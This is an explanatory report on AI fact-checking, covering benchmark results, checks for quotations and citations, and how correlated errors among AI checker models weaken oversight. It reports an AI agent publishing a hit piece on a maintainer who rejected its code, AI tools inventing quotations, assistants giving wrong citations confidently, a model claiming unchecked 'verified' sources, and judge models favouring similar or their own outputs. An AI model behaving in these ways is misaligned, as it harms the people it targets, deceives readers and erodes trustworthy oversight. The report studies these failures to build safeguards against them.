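Researchers have run yearly competitions for automated fact-checkers on AVeriTeC claims and, in 2026, on a successor with pictures. The organisers changed the task each time, so the winning scores of 63%, 33% and 55% can't be compared directly.

All three competitions count a verdict as correct only if the system also found adequate evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams in the 2024 competition could search the web themselves and that most used large commercial models. The organisers compared each system's evidence with the annotators' evidence mainly by matching words, which penalised good evidence that was worded differently.

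*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes much tighter limits for 2025. Systems had to use open models, run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The largest model any team used had 14 billion parameters. The organisers supplied about 1,000 web addresses per claim, with the right evidence among them. An AI judge compared the facts in each system's evidence with those the annotators had collected.

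The new scoring had a large effect. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), which describes the winning system, gives old and new scores for five entries. The winner ranked fourth of the five under the old rules, with 41%, and scored 33% under the new ones. The system with the best old score, 49%, came last of the five under the new rules, with 20%.

The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with images, such as an old photograph presented as new. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that the winner scored 54.6% on 352 claims, compared with 11.4% for a baseline built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only six teams entered the final round.

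Scores for verdicts alone are higher. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists scores from 41.5% to 75.2% on 500 AVeriTeC claims, of which 61% were false. GPT-4o scored 53.2% in one set-up and 74.6% in another, so the system around a model can matter as much as the model.

### Political claims with and without the answer

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The models judged more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models working from memory had F1 scores of roughly 10 to 30%, averaged over the six ratings, and models designed to reason at length did little better.

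Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 50 percentage points and a smaller version's by 35. The two Gemini models with search did worse than comparable models without it, probably because they rarely used sources. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o's score reached 90%, and the average improvement across all set-ups was 233%.

But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. When the models received six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so a model mainly had to find the summary that matched the claim and copy the rating. With web search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so it had some of the same help.

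DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish that, because the information given to the models included the answer. The small model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested was wrong about a quarter of the claims for which it had complete evidence, although stronger models would probably do better.

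The high score is still useful to a publisher for checking old claims. Politicians repeat themselves, so a pipeline that first looks for an existing fact-check can settle many of these claims cheaply. New claims, such as those made at last night's council meeting, won't have a fact-check to find. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news, and they expect performance on it may be worse.

### A good verdict and a good fact-check

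A checker can reach the right verdict by luck, with irrelevant evidence or a bad explanation. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FactArena, which tests the whole procedure. Sixteen models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 split complex claims into smaller ones, gathered evidence, and gave a verdict with an explanation. A panel of AI judges then compared the models' work in pairs and ranked the models.

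| Model | Correct verdicts | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% | 4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 65.0% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.3% | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.9% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 2 |

The difference between the two measures doesn't make the overall rank a better guide. DeepSeek-R1 came second even though it had only two verdicts to choose from and was wrong about nearly half the claims. The judges rewarded explanations that were informative and easy to read, and a well-written explanation of a wrong verdict may do more harm than a clumsy one. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human experts 75% of the time.

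The accuracy figures probably underestimate how well the models would do in a working newsroom, because each model was given only the title and a short extract of the top Google result, and a person would also make many mistakes with so little evidence.

### Why the scores are not comparable

It is tempting to put all these results in one ranking, in which 90% on PolitiFact's claims would beat 33% on AVeriTeC's. The conditions differed too much for that:

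| Test | Models | Possible verdicts | Evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC competition, 2025 | Open, up to 14 billion parameters | 4 | Supplied, among about 1,000 web addresses per claim | 33.2%, counting only verdicts with adequate evidence |
| AVerImaTeC competition, 2026 | Chosen by each team | 4 | Supplied among other pages, or from web search | 54.6%, counting only verdicts with adequate evidence |
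| PolitiFact claims | 15, from 2024 and early 2025 | 6, or no verdict | Memory, web search, or summaries with the verdict | F1 of 90%, with the summaries |
| FactArena | 16, from 2024 and early 2025 | 2 | Extract of the top search result | 66.5% |
| Small stores and full collections | Qwen 3.5 9B | 3 or 4 | Supplied, then searched for | 83% and 66%, both on FEVER, each with the best of several search methods |
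| Evidence hidden in other text | 5 open models | 2 | Supplied | 85%, without the other text |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two possible verdicts and about 17% with six. Accuracy also depends on the share of claims that are false. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims they suspect, so 71.9% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test were false, as were 78.1% of those in the 2026 competition. Most claims in a news draft are presumably true. A checker that leans towards "refuted" gets many AVeriTeC verdicts right, but in a newsroom it would flag many accurate sentences. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these false alarms from missed errors, although the two affect an article differently.

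Accuracy also depends heavily on whether a system can find a published fact-check. The 2026 competition's organisers removed fact-checking sites from the evidence they supplied. PolitiFact's articles, by contrast, were available on the web to any model with a search tool.

The evidence in these tests is also tidier than in daily work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) criticises the standard collections for assuming that evidence is clean and complete. The claims are tidier too. For the 2025 AVeriTeC test, two annotators judged each claim independently. If they disagreed, another pair tried, and if that pair also disagreed, the organisers dropped the claim. The test therefore leaves out many of the claims that people find hardest to agree on.

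Nobody appears to have published comparable scores for the leading companies' models from the second half of 2026. The tests of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered only how well they select claims, and *VEX-Bench* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate costs, not to measure the accuracy of its verdicts. Newer models probably judge evidence better than those in the table, and that improvement should help most when a pipeline already has the right passage.

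### Claims that remain hard

A better model doesn't help when the evidence for a claim hasn't been published yet. If a mayor resigns at 9:00, a search at 9:02 may return only older pages in which she is still in office, and the checker could wrongly conclude that the evidence contradicts the resignation. Comparing the dates of the pages with the date of the claim would prevent this error, but it wouldn't confirm the resignation. The pipeline has to wait, search again or rely on the original announcement.

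Some numbers appear in no source and have to be calculated. In the small-store test, Pavlíček and colleagues looked at 15 claims on which their model gave no firm verdict despite having complete evidence. In four of these, the model had failed to take a further step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because a model can pick out the €300,000 and the €240,000 and an ordinary program can do the division.

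Claims about causes are harder to check. The business register can show that three shops shut after the bridge closed, but not why. A checker would need to know how those shops were doing before March, whether shops on other streets also shut, and what the owners say. Akhtar and colleagues consider causal claims harder to verify than numerical ones. Causal claims made up only 8.1% of the claims in the 2025 competition, compared with 38.8% for numerical claims.

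Failing to catch omissions is probably the biggest weakness of checking claims one at a time. AVeriTeC includes a claim by the American politician Morgan Griffith that the US had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Total emissions did fall, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. But the evidence also includes an estimate that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018, so the annotators chose the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Only 1.7% of the claims in the 2025 test had that verdict, so a system could ignore the problem with little effect on its score.

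Huang and colleagues also had models use seven methods to turn accurate articles into misleading ones. With four of these methods, the checking agent still found support for more than 70% of the claims in the misleading versions. An article can therefore pass most of its individual checks and still mislead readers.

Finally, sometimes only a witness knows whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues' agent could search only the public web, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. The false articles often combined real institutions with invented people, so confirming that an institution exists is little evidence that the rest of the story is true.

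### When "not enough evidence" is the right verdict

A checker that must choose between true and false has to guess about claims like these. A verdict of "not enough evidence" is more useful, because the pipeline can then search again, wait, ask someone or cut the sentence. In the bridge paragraph, it can cut the claim that drivers were relieved without anyone having to prove that they weren't.

Current systems both miss this verdict and overuse it. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. They also tested ten models with identical evidence, and each could not decide some claims that the annotators had settled. The share ranged from 8% to 38% and was not consistently lower for larger models. A pipeline that deleted every sentence its model could not decide would lose a lot of accurate reporting.

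Badly written rules can make this worse. In the small-store test, one rule sent claims containing reporting verbs for an extra review of who had said what. The word "states" triggered it in a claim about revenue going to states in Nigeria, and "declared" triggered it in a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

The verdict is also more useful with a reason attached. Sometimes the evidence exists but the software failed to read it. In the 2026 competition, the winning team found that some of the supplied pages were empty because of login walls, and that others contained only menus or cookie notices. Loading the pages in a real browser recovered 24.4% more text for checking the written part of the claims. If the council's traffic notice fails to load, the checker should try again before questioning the reopening.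 If the notice loads but doesn't mention the date, the pipeline needs another source. If the only possible evidence is a driver's opinion, more searching wastes money, and the writing agent should leave the sentence out.

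## Checking quotations, citations and attributions

Quotation marks add the claim that a particular person used exactly those words. A checker that compares only meanings can miss a false quotation. Suppose the town's engineer wrote in a report that the Mill Street bridge would become unsafe by next winter, and a draft quotes her as saying "That bridge is a disaster waiting to happen". The checker might well decide that her report supports the sentence, although she never said it.

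A pipeline can check quotations and links with four tests, listed here in rough order of cost:

| Test | What can run it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cited page exists | An ordinary program | Invented and broken links | Real pages about something else |
| 2. The quoted words appear on it | An ordinary program | Invented and altered quotations | Real words credited to the wrong person |
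| 3. The named person said them | A program in simple cases, otherwise a model or a phone call | Wrong speakers | Quotations taken out of context |
| 4. The passage supports the sentence that cites it | A model or a person | Misleading quotations and irrelevant links | False statements in the source itself |

The first two tests need no AI model and cost almost nothing, so a pipeline can repeat them every time an agent rewrites the draft. The third can become the most expensive if somebody has to find a recording or reach the speaker.

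### Matching the words

For the first test, a program opens the link. Some sites show their homepage when an address is bad, so the program should also compare the page's headline with the one in the claim record. If the link fails, a copy in a web archive can show that the page once existed and that no model invented it.

The second test takes more steps:

1. Find every passage in quotation marks, along with its speaker and source.
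2. Open the saved copy of the source, because the live page may have changed.
3. Remove differences that don't matter, such as curly or straight quotation marks, line breaks, and a comma or capital letter at the edge of the quotation. Leave words and digits alone.
4. Search the source for the passage.
5. If it isn't there, find the most similar passage and mark the words that differ.

If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program should search for each piece separately and require the pieces to appear in order and close together. Even then, "The bridge is … safe to use" would match a source that reads "The bridge is no longer safe to use". The program can't judge whether an omission is fair, but it can pass the missing words to whatever runs the fourth test. Words in square brackets need similar treatment. If the draft has "[the council]" where the source has "they", a model has to confirm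 that "they" refers to the council.

A translated quotation won't match the text of its source, so the claim record should also include the original wording. A program can match that wording to the source, and a model or a translator then only has to compare it with the translation. The article should also tell readers that the quotation is a translation. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of the news industry's AI mistakes, does this when it quotes a Danish editor, noting that Google translated the remarks.

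The hardest case is a paraphrase in quotation marks. Suppose a councillor said "We cannot put this off for another year" and the draft quotes him as saying "We can't delay this any longer". The meaning is about right, but he didn't say those words. A gate can replace them with the words in the source, or remove the quotation marks and report the remark indirectly. It shouldn't accept a close match, because a single missing word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning.

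For speech, the source is usually a transcript. If software misheard a word when it made the transcript, the wrong word will match perfectly.

### Who said it and what they meant

The third test is easy when a transcript names the speaker before each remark, but in a news report a model may have to work out who "she" is. A page that credits words to someone is weak evidence if its author copied them from elsewhere. Quotes from the art therapist who probably doesn't exist would pass the first two tests, since *Forbes* did publish them. A better check is to compare the words with a recording, an official transcript or something the speaker published.

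A quotation can pass the first three tests and still mislead. Suppose a draft contains this passage:

> The council closed the Mill Street bridge for no good reason. "The bridge is safe to use," the town's engineer wrote in her report.

The report is on the council's website, the quoted words are in it, and the engineer wrote them. But her full sentence reads "The bridge is safe to use, but it will not be by next winter unless the council repairs it." She was arguing for the closure, so the quotation fails the fourth test.

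A program can flag quotations that stop before the end of the original sentence, especially if the next word is "but", "unless" or "if". It would miss a qualification two paragraphs later, so a model or a person still needs to read the surrounding text.

### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, identified the account as an AI agent and rejected the change. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's website, attacking Shambaugh and accusing him of gatekeeping.

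The agent may not have acted alone. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch.

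On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland about the attack. Nobody from the site had contacted Shambaugh. The article quoted his blog, but he saw that he had never written the quoted words. In one quotation, he supposedly warned that AI agents can "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Another was about how hard it will become to separate human intent from machine output. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* confirms that the second quotation doesn't appear in the blog either.

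Shambaugh publicly asked for a correction, and Ars Technica removed the article later that Friday, according to 404 Media. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". By the end of the month, Edwards no longer worked there.

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents, so he guessed that ChatGPT had failed to open it and made up plausible quotations. Edwards gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. He was working from bed with a fever and tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. His notes then contained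 a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he never compared with the blog.

The second test would have caught the mistake whichever explanation is right, because a search of the cited blog for any of the invented sentences would have found nothing. The first test would have missed it, since the blog existed. Calling Shambaugh would also have worked, though more slowly. The fourth test might have missed it because, on Edwards's account, the quotations paraphrased the blog, and a model checking whether the blog supported them could reasonably have accepted them.

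A checker can also run into the blog's block on AI agents. If it can't open the page, the gate should hold the quotation rather than pass it unchecked. A saved copy of the post would avoid this problem. It would also show whether Shambaugh had edited the post after Ars Technica quoted it, as one reader of the blog wondered. The copy has to be of the original post, because a pipeline that looked for Shambaugh's words in the Ars Technica article would have found an exact match for every invented sentence.

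Tobitt reports that Ars Technica's guidelines now forbid using AI tools to generate, extract or summarise anything that an article attributes to a named source. A newsroom run by agents can't follow that rule as it stands, but it can keep models from writing out quotations themselves. The writing agent chooses a numbered passage from the saved source, and an ordinary program copies the words into the draft. This prevents the agent from inventing a quotation, though it might still pick an unfair one. The matching test needs to run again just before publication, in case a later agent has changed the wording.

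### Other summaries that became quotations

Several other journalists made much the same mistake as Edwards in 2026, according to Tobitt's list. *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign and run again. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech the newspaper now quotes, Poilievre instead said voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians. The newspaper issued the correction more than two weeks after publication.

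Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used AI tools to summarise reports for his blog about journalism, and trusted the results. A reporter for the Dutch newspaper *NRC* found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 posts. At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, a tool was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article. The article apparently never reached the tool, which invented material instead of returning an error message. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations.

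An editor is unlikely to notice an invented quotation that sounds like the speaker. If the original texts are available, searching them for the quoted words would probably catch most of these fabrications, and it doesn't require anyone to be suspicious first.

### How often AI tools cite the wrong source

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. Researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3.

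Many answers would have failed the first test. Across Grok 3's answers to 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages, and more than half of Google Gemini's responses cited invented or broken URLs. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

An ordinary search engine could have done much better, because the researchers used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results. The AI tools were at a disadvantage because some publishers had blocked their access, but they could have declined to answer. ChatGPT never declined, and it identified 134 articles incorrectly. It expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, so it gave at least 119 wrong answers without any warning. The researchers ran each query once, and a second run could have produced different answers.

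The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested a more typical use. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, found in 31% of the answers, followed by accuracy, in 20%.

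| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. About 18% of the other three assistants' answers had a significant sourcing problem. That category also includes answers with no sources, so it doesn't measure how often a link fails to support a claim. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder.

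One of Gemini's answers would have failed several tests. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information. The link worked, so the answer would have passed the first test, but a search of the linked page for the quotation would have found nothing. The quotation also differed from Radio France's transcript in tense and had an extra "non, non" at the end. Correcting the words and the link wouldn't have been enough, because the programme was satire and Gemini presented it as fact.

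The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's own part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. But the assistants also declined to answer less often, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first study.

### Links beside claims they don't support

More recent evidence suggests that invented web addresses have become rare. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the cited addresses, 1 to 2% were hallucinated. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Tow Center's result, because the users asked about all kinds of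 things and rarely needed the source of an exact passage.

The citations did much worse on the fourth test. Amani and colleagues split the answers into claims and had models judge whether the cited pages supported them. Depending on the platform, the citation right after a claim supported it only 30 to 46% of the time. Other claims were supported by another citation in the same answer or by a page the assistant had found but not cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, these uncited pages supported 14 to 53% of all claims. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support on any page the researchers could examine.

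A gate that deleted every sentence whose nearest link didn't support it would therefore remove more than half of the claims, including many with good evidence on another page. A better gate would search all the pages the agent opened and, if one supports the claim, change the link to that page. This requires the pipeline to keep those pages, including the ones the writing agent didn't cite.

Unsupported claims deserve more suspicion. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factual accuracy on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A model gave these scores, and its ratings of answer quality were within one point of human ratings only 67 to 77% of the time. The judgements of whether a page supported a claim were more reliable, matching human judgements in 93% of the sampled cases.

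### False alerts under the BBC's name

Software can also attribute a claim to a publisher without quoting it or adding a link. In December 2024, an Apple iPhone feature that combined several notifications into one summary showed some users of the BBC's app a false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, but the summary appeared under its name and logo. The following month, another summary described Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final.

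The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The first two tests would not have helped, because there was no link to open and no quotation to match. Only the fourth test, comparing the summary with the original alerts, could have caught the errors. Littler did win the final, so a checker that searched the web a day later would have found the claim true, even though the BBC's alert had not supported it.

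A publisher can lose readers' trust when an AI summary of its work contains errors, even if the publisher did nothing wrong. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU and BBC, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less in that case. For short alerts, the safest choice is to show the publisher's own headline unchanged.

### When a model says it has verified its sources

In April 2026, an article on the news site Space Daily began with the sentence "Now I have all the verified sources I need." According to the next sentence, the article would contain exactly four or five links to "real, verified URLs". This opening was evidently a message an AI model had written about its work, published as part of the article. Tobitt credits the discovery to the technology site Futurism.

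Space Daily is more than 30 years old and receives an estimated ten million page views a month, according to Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*. Its owner, Brown Brothers Media, has bought established publications whose old reputations are now a poor guide to their reliability. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, count many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the company's sites. At that rate, it may well be that nobody read even the first line of the article with the invented engineer. The company now says that human editors review and approve articles before publication.

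A simple program could have caught the sentence by searching for phrases such as "Let me write the article". Outlets with human editors need this check too. In May, *The Telegraph* published a story containing what appeared to be a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings.

The word "verified" is weak evidence that the sources are good. The model was probably told to include four or five verified links, and it was likely to say it had found them whether or not it had opened a single page. Some of the links may have been good, but the sentence would have read the same if they were not. Asking for a fixed number of links could also make the sources worse, since a model with two useful ones may add two irrelevant ones to reach four.

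Inside a pipeline, an agent's message that it has "checked all quotations" can easily persuade the next agent to skip the check. Results recorded by the program that ran the check are better evidence, as long as agents can't rewrite them. The program can enter these results in the claim record, including where in the saved copy it found each quotation. If the record has no entry for a quotation, the gate should treat the quotation as unchecked and run the test itself.

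## Using other AI models as checkers

When a program can't settle a claim by matching words, a pipeline can ask a second AI model to check it. This helps only if the second model catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers look up the traffic on the Mill Street bridge, both find the two-year-old article, and both approve the figure of 9,000 vehicles a day. The publisher has paid for a second check that added no protection.

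### How much a second checker adds

Take two checkers with the same miss rate, m. Their misses have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they miss the same claims only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a false claim is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Two AI checkers catch fewer false claims between them when they tend to miss the same ones. If each checker misses 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 0.2² = 4% get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points, so 12% get past both. Of every 20 false claims that one checker misses, the other then catches 8 instead of 16.

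These figures assume that the gate stops a claim if either checker flags it, a rule that also produces more false alarms. The table assumes that each checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims, with the same correlation as for the misses:

| Checkers and rule | False claims let through | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent checkers, either can stop a claim | 4% | 19% |
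| Two checkers with r = 0.5, either can stop a claim | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two checkers with r = 0.5, both must flag a claim to stop it | 28% | 5.5% |

If both checkers have to flag a claim, the pair lets through more false claims than a single checker would.

### How often models share mistakes

Language models share many more mistakes than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks from the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

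These percentages aren't values of r, because they leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Errors in the answer key could also inflate them, since two models that gave the right answer would then count as sharing a mistake. Still, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

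Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to fact-checking. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Across 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

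n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, adding more models would never raise the total above the equivalent of 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, because many of the pairs divided the human readers. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the readers agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

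Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and other models that newer ones now outperform, but the newer ones don't seem to err more independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

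If those figures held for false claims in a news draft, two leading models that each missed 8% of the claims would both miss the same 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Better models may share more mistakes because they fail only on the hardest cases. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for the small models, and the correlation among leading models barely changed. The explanation could still be right, because different cases may be hard for large models.

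### Models that judge similar text

The checker can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the article. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark answers from 39 other models without seeing the correct answers. They used a separate multiple-choice test to measure how similar each judge was to each model it marked. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity.

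Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another and also get higher marks for being right more often. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was ten percentage points more accurate.

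Shared beliefs explain some of this, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Some models also favour their own text for its style, which researchers call self-preference. *UDA* (2025) found that this bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one collection of answers, so some models underrated their own work. Most of this research is about judging which of two answers is better, so it doesn't measure how many false claims a model would miss in an article it wrote.

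A model can also be too harsh on its own work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer tested, but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Only 15% of their rejections led to a useful repair, compared with 43% for a reviewer from another model family. According to the title, the difference comes from the reviewer's capability, so a more capable reviewer from the same family might have done just as well.

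### Choosing a different model

A publisher that wants independent checkers might buy models from two companies, as Redazione Zero does for gathering news. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to validate product data, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined two families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models (0.40 within Google's Gemini family and 0.42 between companies).

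Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested this on 300 claims from AVeriTeC in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). They gave every system the same passages, so none could gain an advantage by searching. In their "Tribunal" system, two roles propose quotations for or against a claim. A program checks that the quotations exist, and an auditor then judges what each one shows without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program derives a verdict from the quotations the auditor accepts, or gives no verdict if the auditor accepts none.

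Replacing a Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of those made by a single Qwen judge. When the models worked alone, size affected the similarity of their errors more than developer did. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical errors), the larger Qwen model's errors had a similarity of 0.78 to Gemma's and 0.52 to those of a smaller Qwen model.

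Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one. If the leading model missed 8% of false claims and the small one 34%, the formula, adjusted for unequal miss rates, gives a joint miss rate of about 3.6%, lower than the 4.8% for two leading models. But a checker that is wrong a third of the time would also flag many true claims. The small model might still be useful for deciding which claims need another search, as long as it can't delete anything.

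### Giving the checker different material

Two checkers can't correct each other if both read the same wrong page. In tests by Yu and colleagues, agents lost far more accuracy when they all received the same false information than when only one did. For the bridge repairs, one checker could read the council minutes while another read the list of payments. *Tool-MAD* (2026) uses a similar design, in which one agent retrieves stored documents, another searches the web, and they debate the claim.

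None of these studies compares two copies of one model reading separate evidence with two different models reading the same evidence, which would test this idea directly. Separate searches can also lead back to the same press release, so the pipeline would still have to count the original sources.

Another option is to hide the writer's reasoning from the checker. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning easily persuades weak judges to accept wrong answers, and that well-written but misleading reasoning can fool strong ones too. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) hides the reasoning by giving the reviewer only the finished text, in a new session. The benefit may be small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and found an F1 score of 28.6% for fresh sessions and 27.1% for reviews in the original session,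 a difference that chance could explain.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and has a second model inspect the reasoning, because some errors don't show in the final answer. A gate could do both by having the checker judge the sentence against its source first, then showing it the writer's reasoning only after it has recorded a verdict.

### Asking for objections and holding debates

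The instructions given to a checker can matter as much as the choice of model. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice when a step is missing from a chain of reasoning. The detection rate was 31% with a general request to find errors. It rose to 79% with a list of error types to look for, while the share of sound reasoning wrongly flagged stayed at 20%. A request aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 50%.

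Telling a checker to look for objections is promising because checking claims one by one rarely catches what an article leaves out. For example, the checker could look for the strongest reason to think the bridge closure did not drive three shops out of business. But a model told to object will usually find an objection, so the gate should act on one only if a source supports it. The Tribunal includes a role that looks for counter-evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't run a version without that role, so its contribution is unknown.

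In a debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that most of the benefit comes from having several answers, not from discussing them. They tested five copies of a model on seven collections of questions:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
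| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

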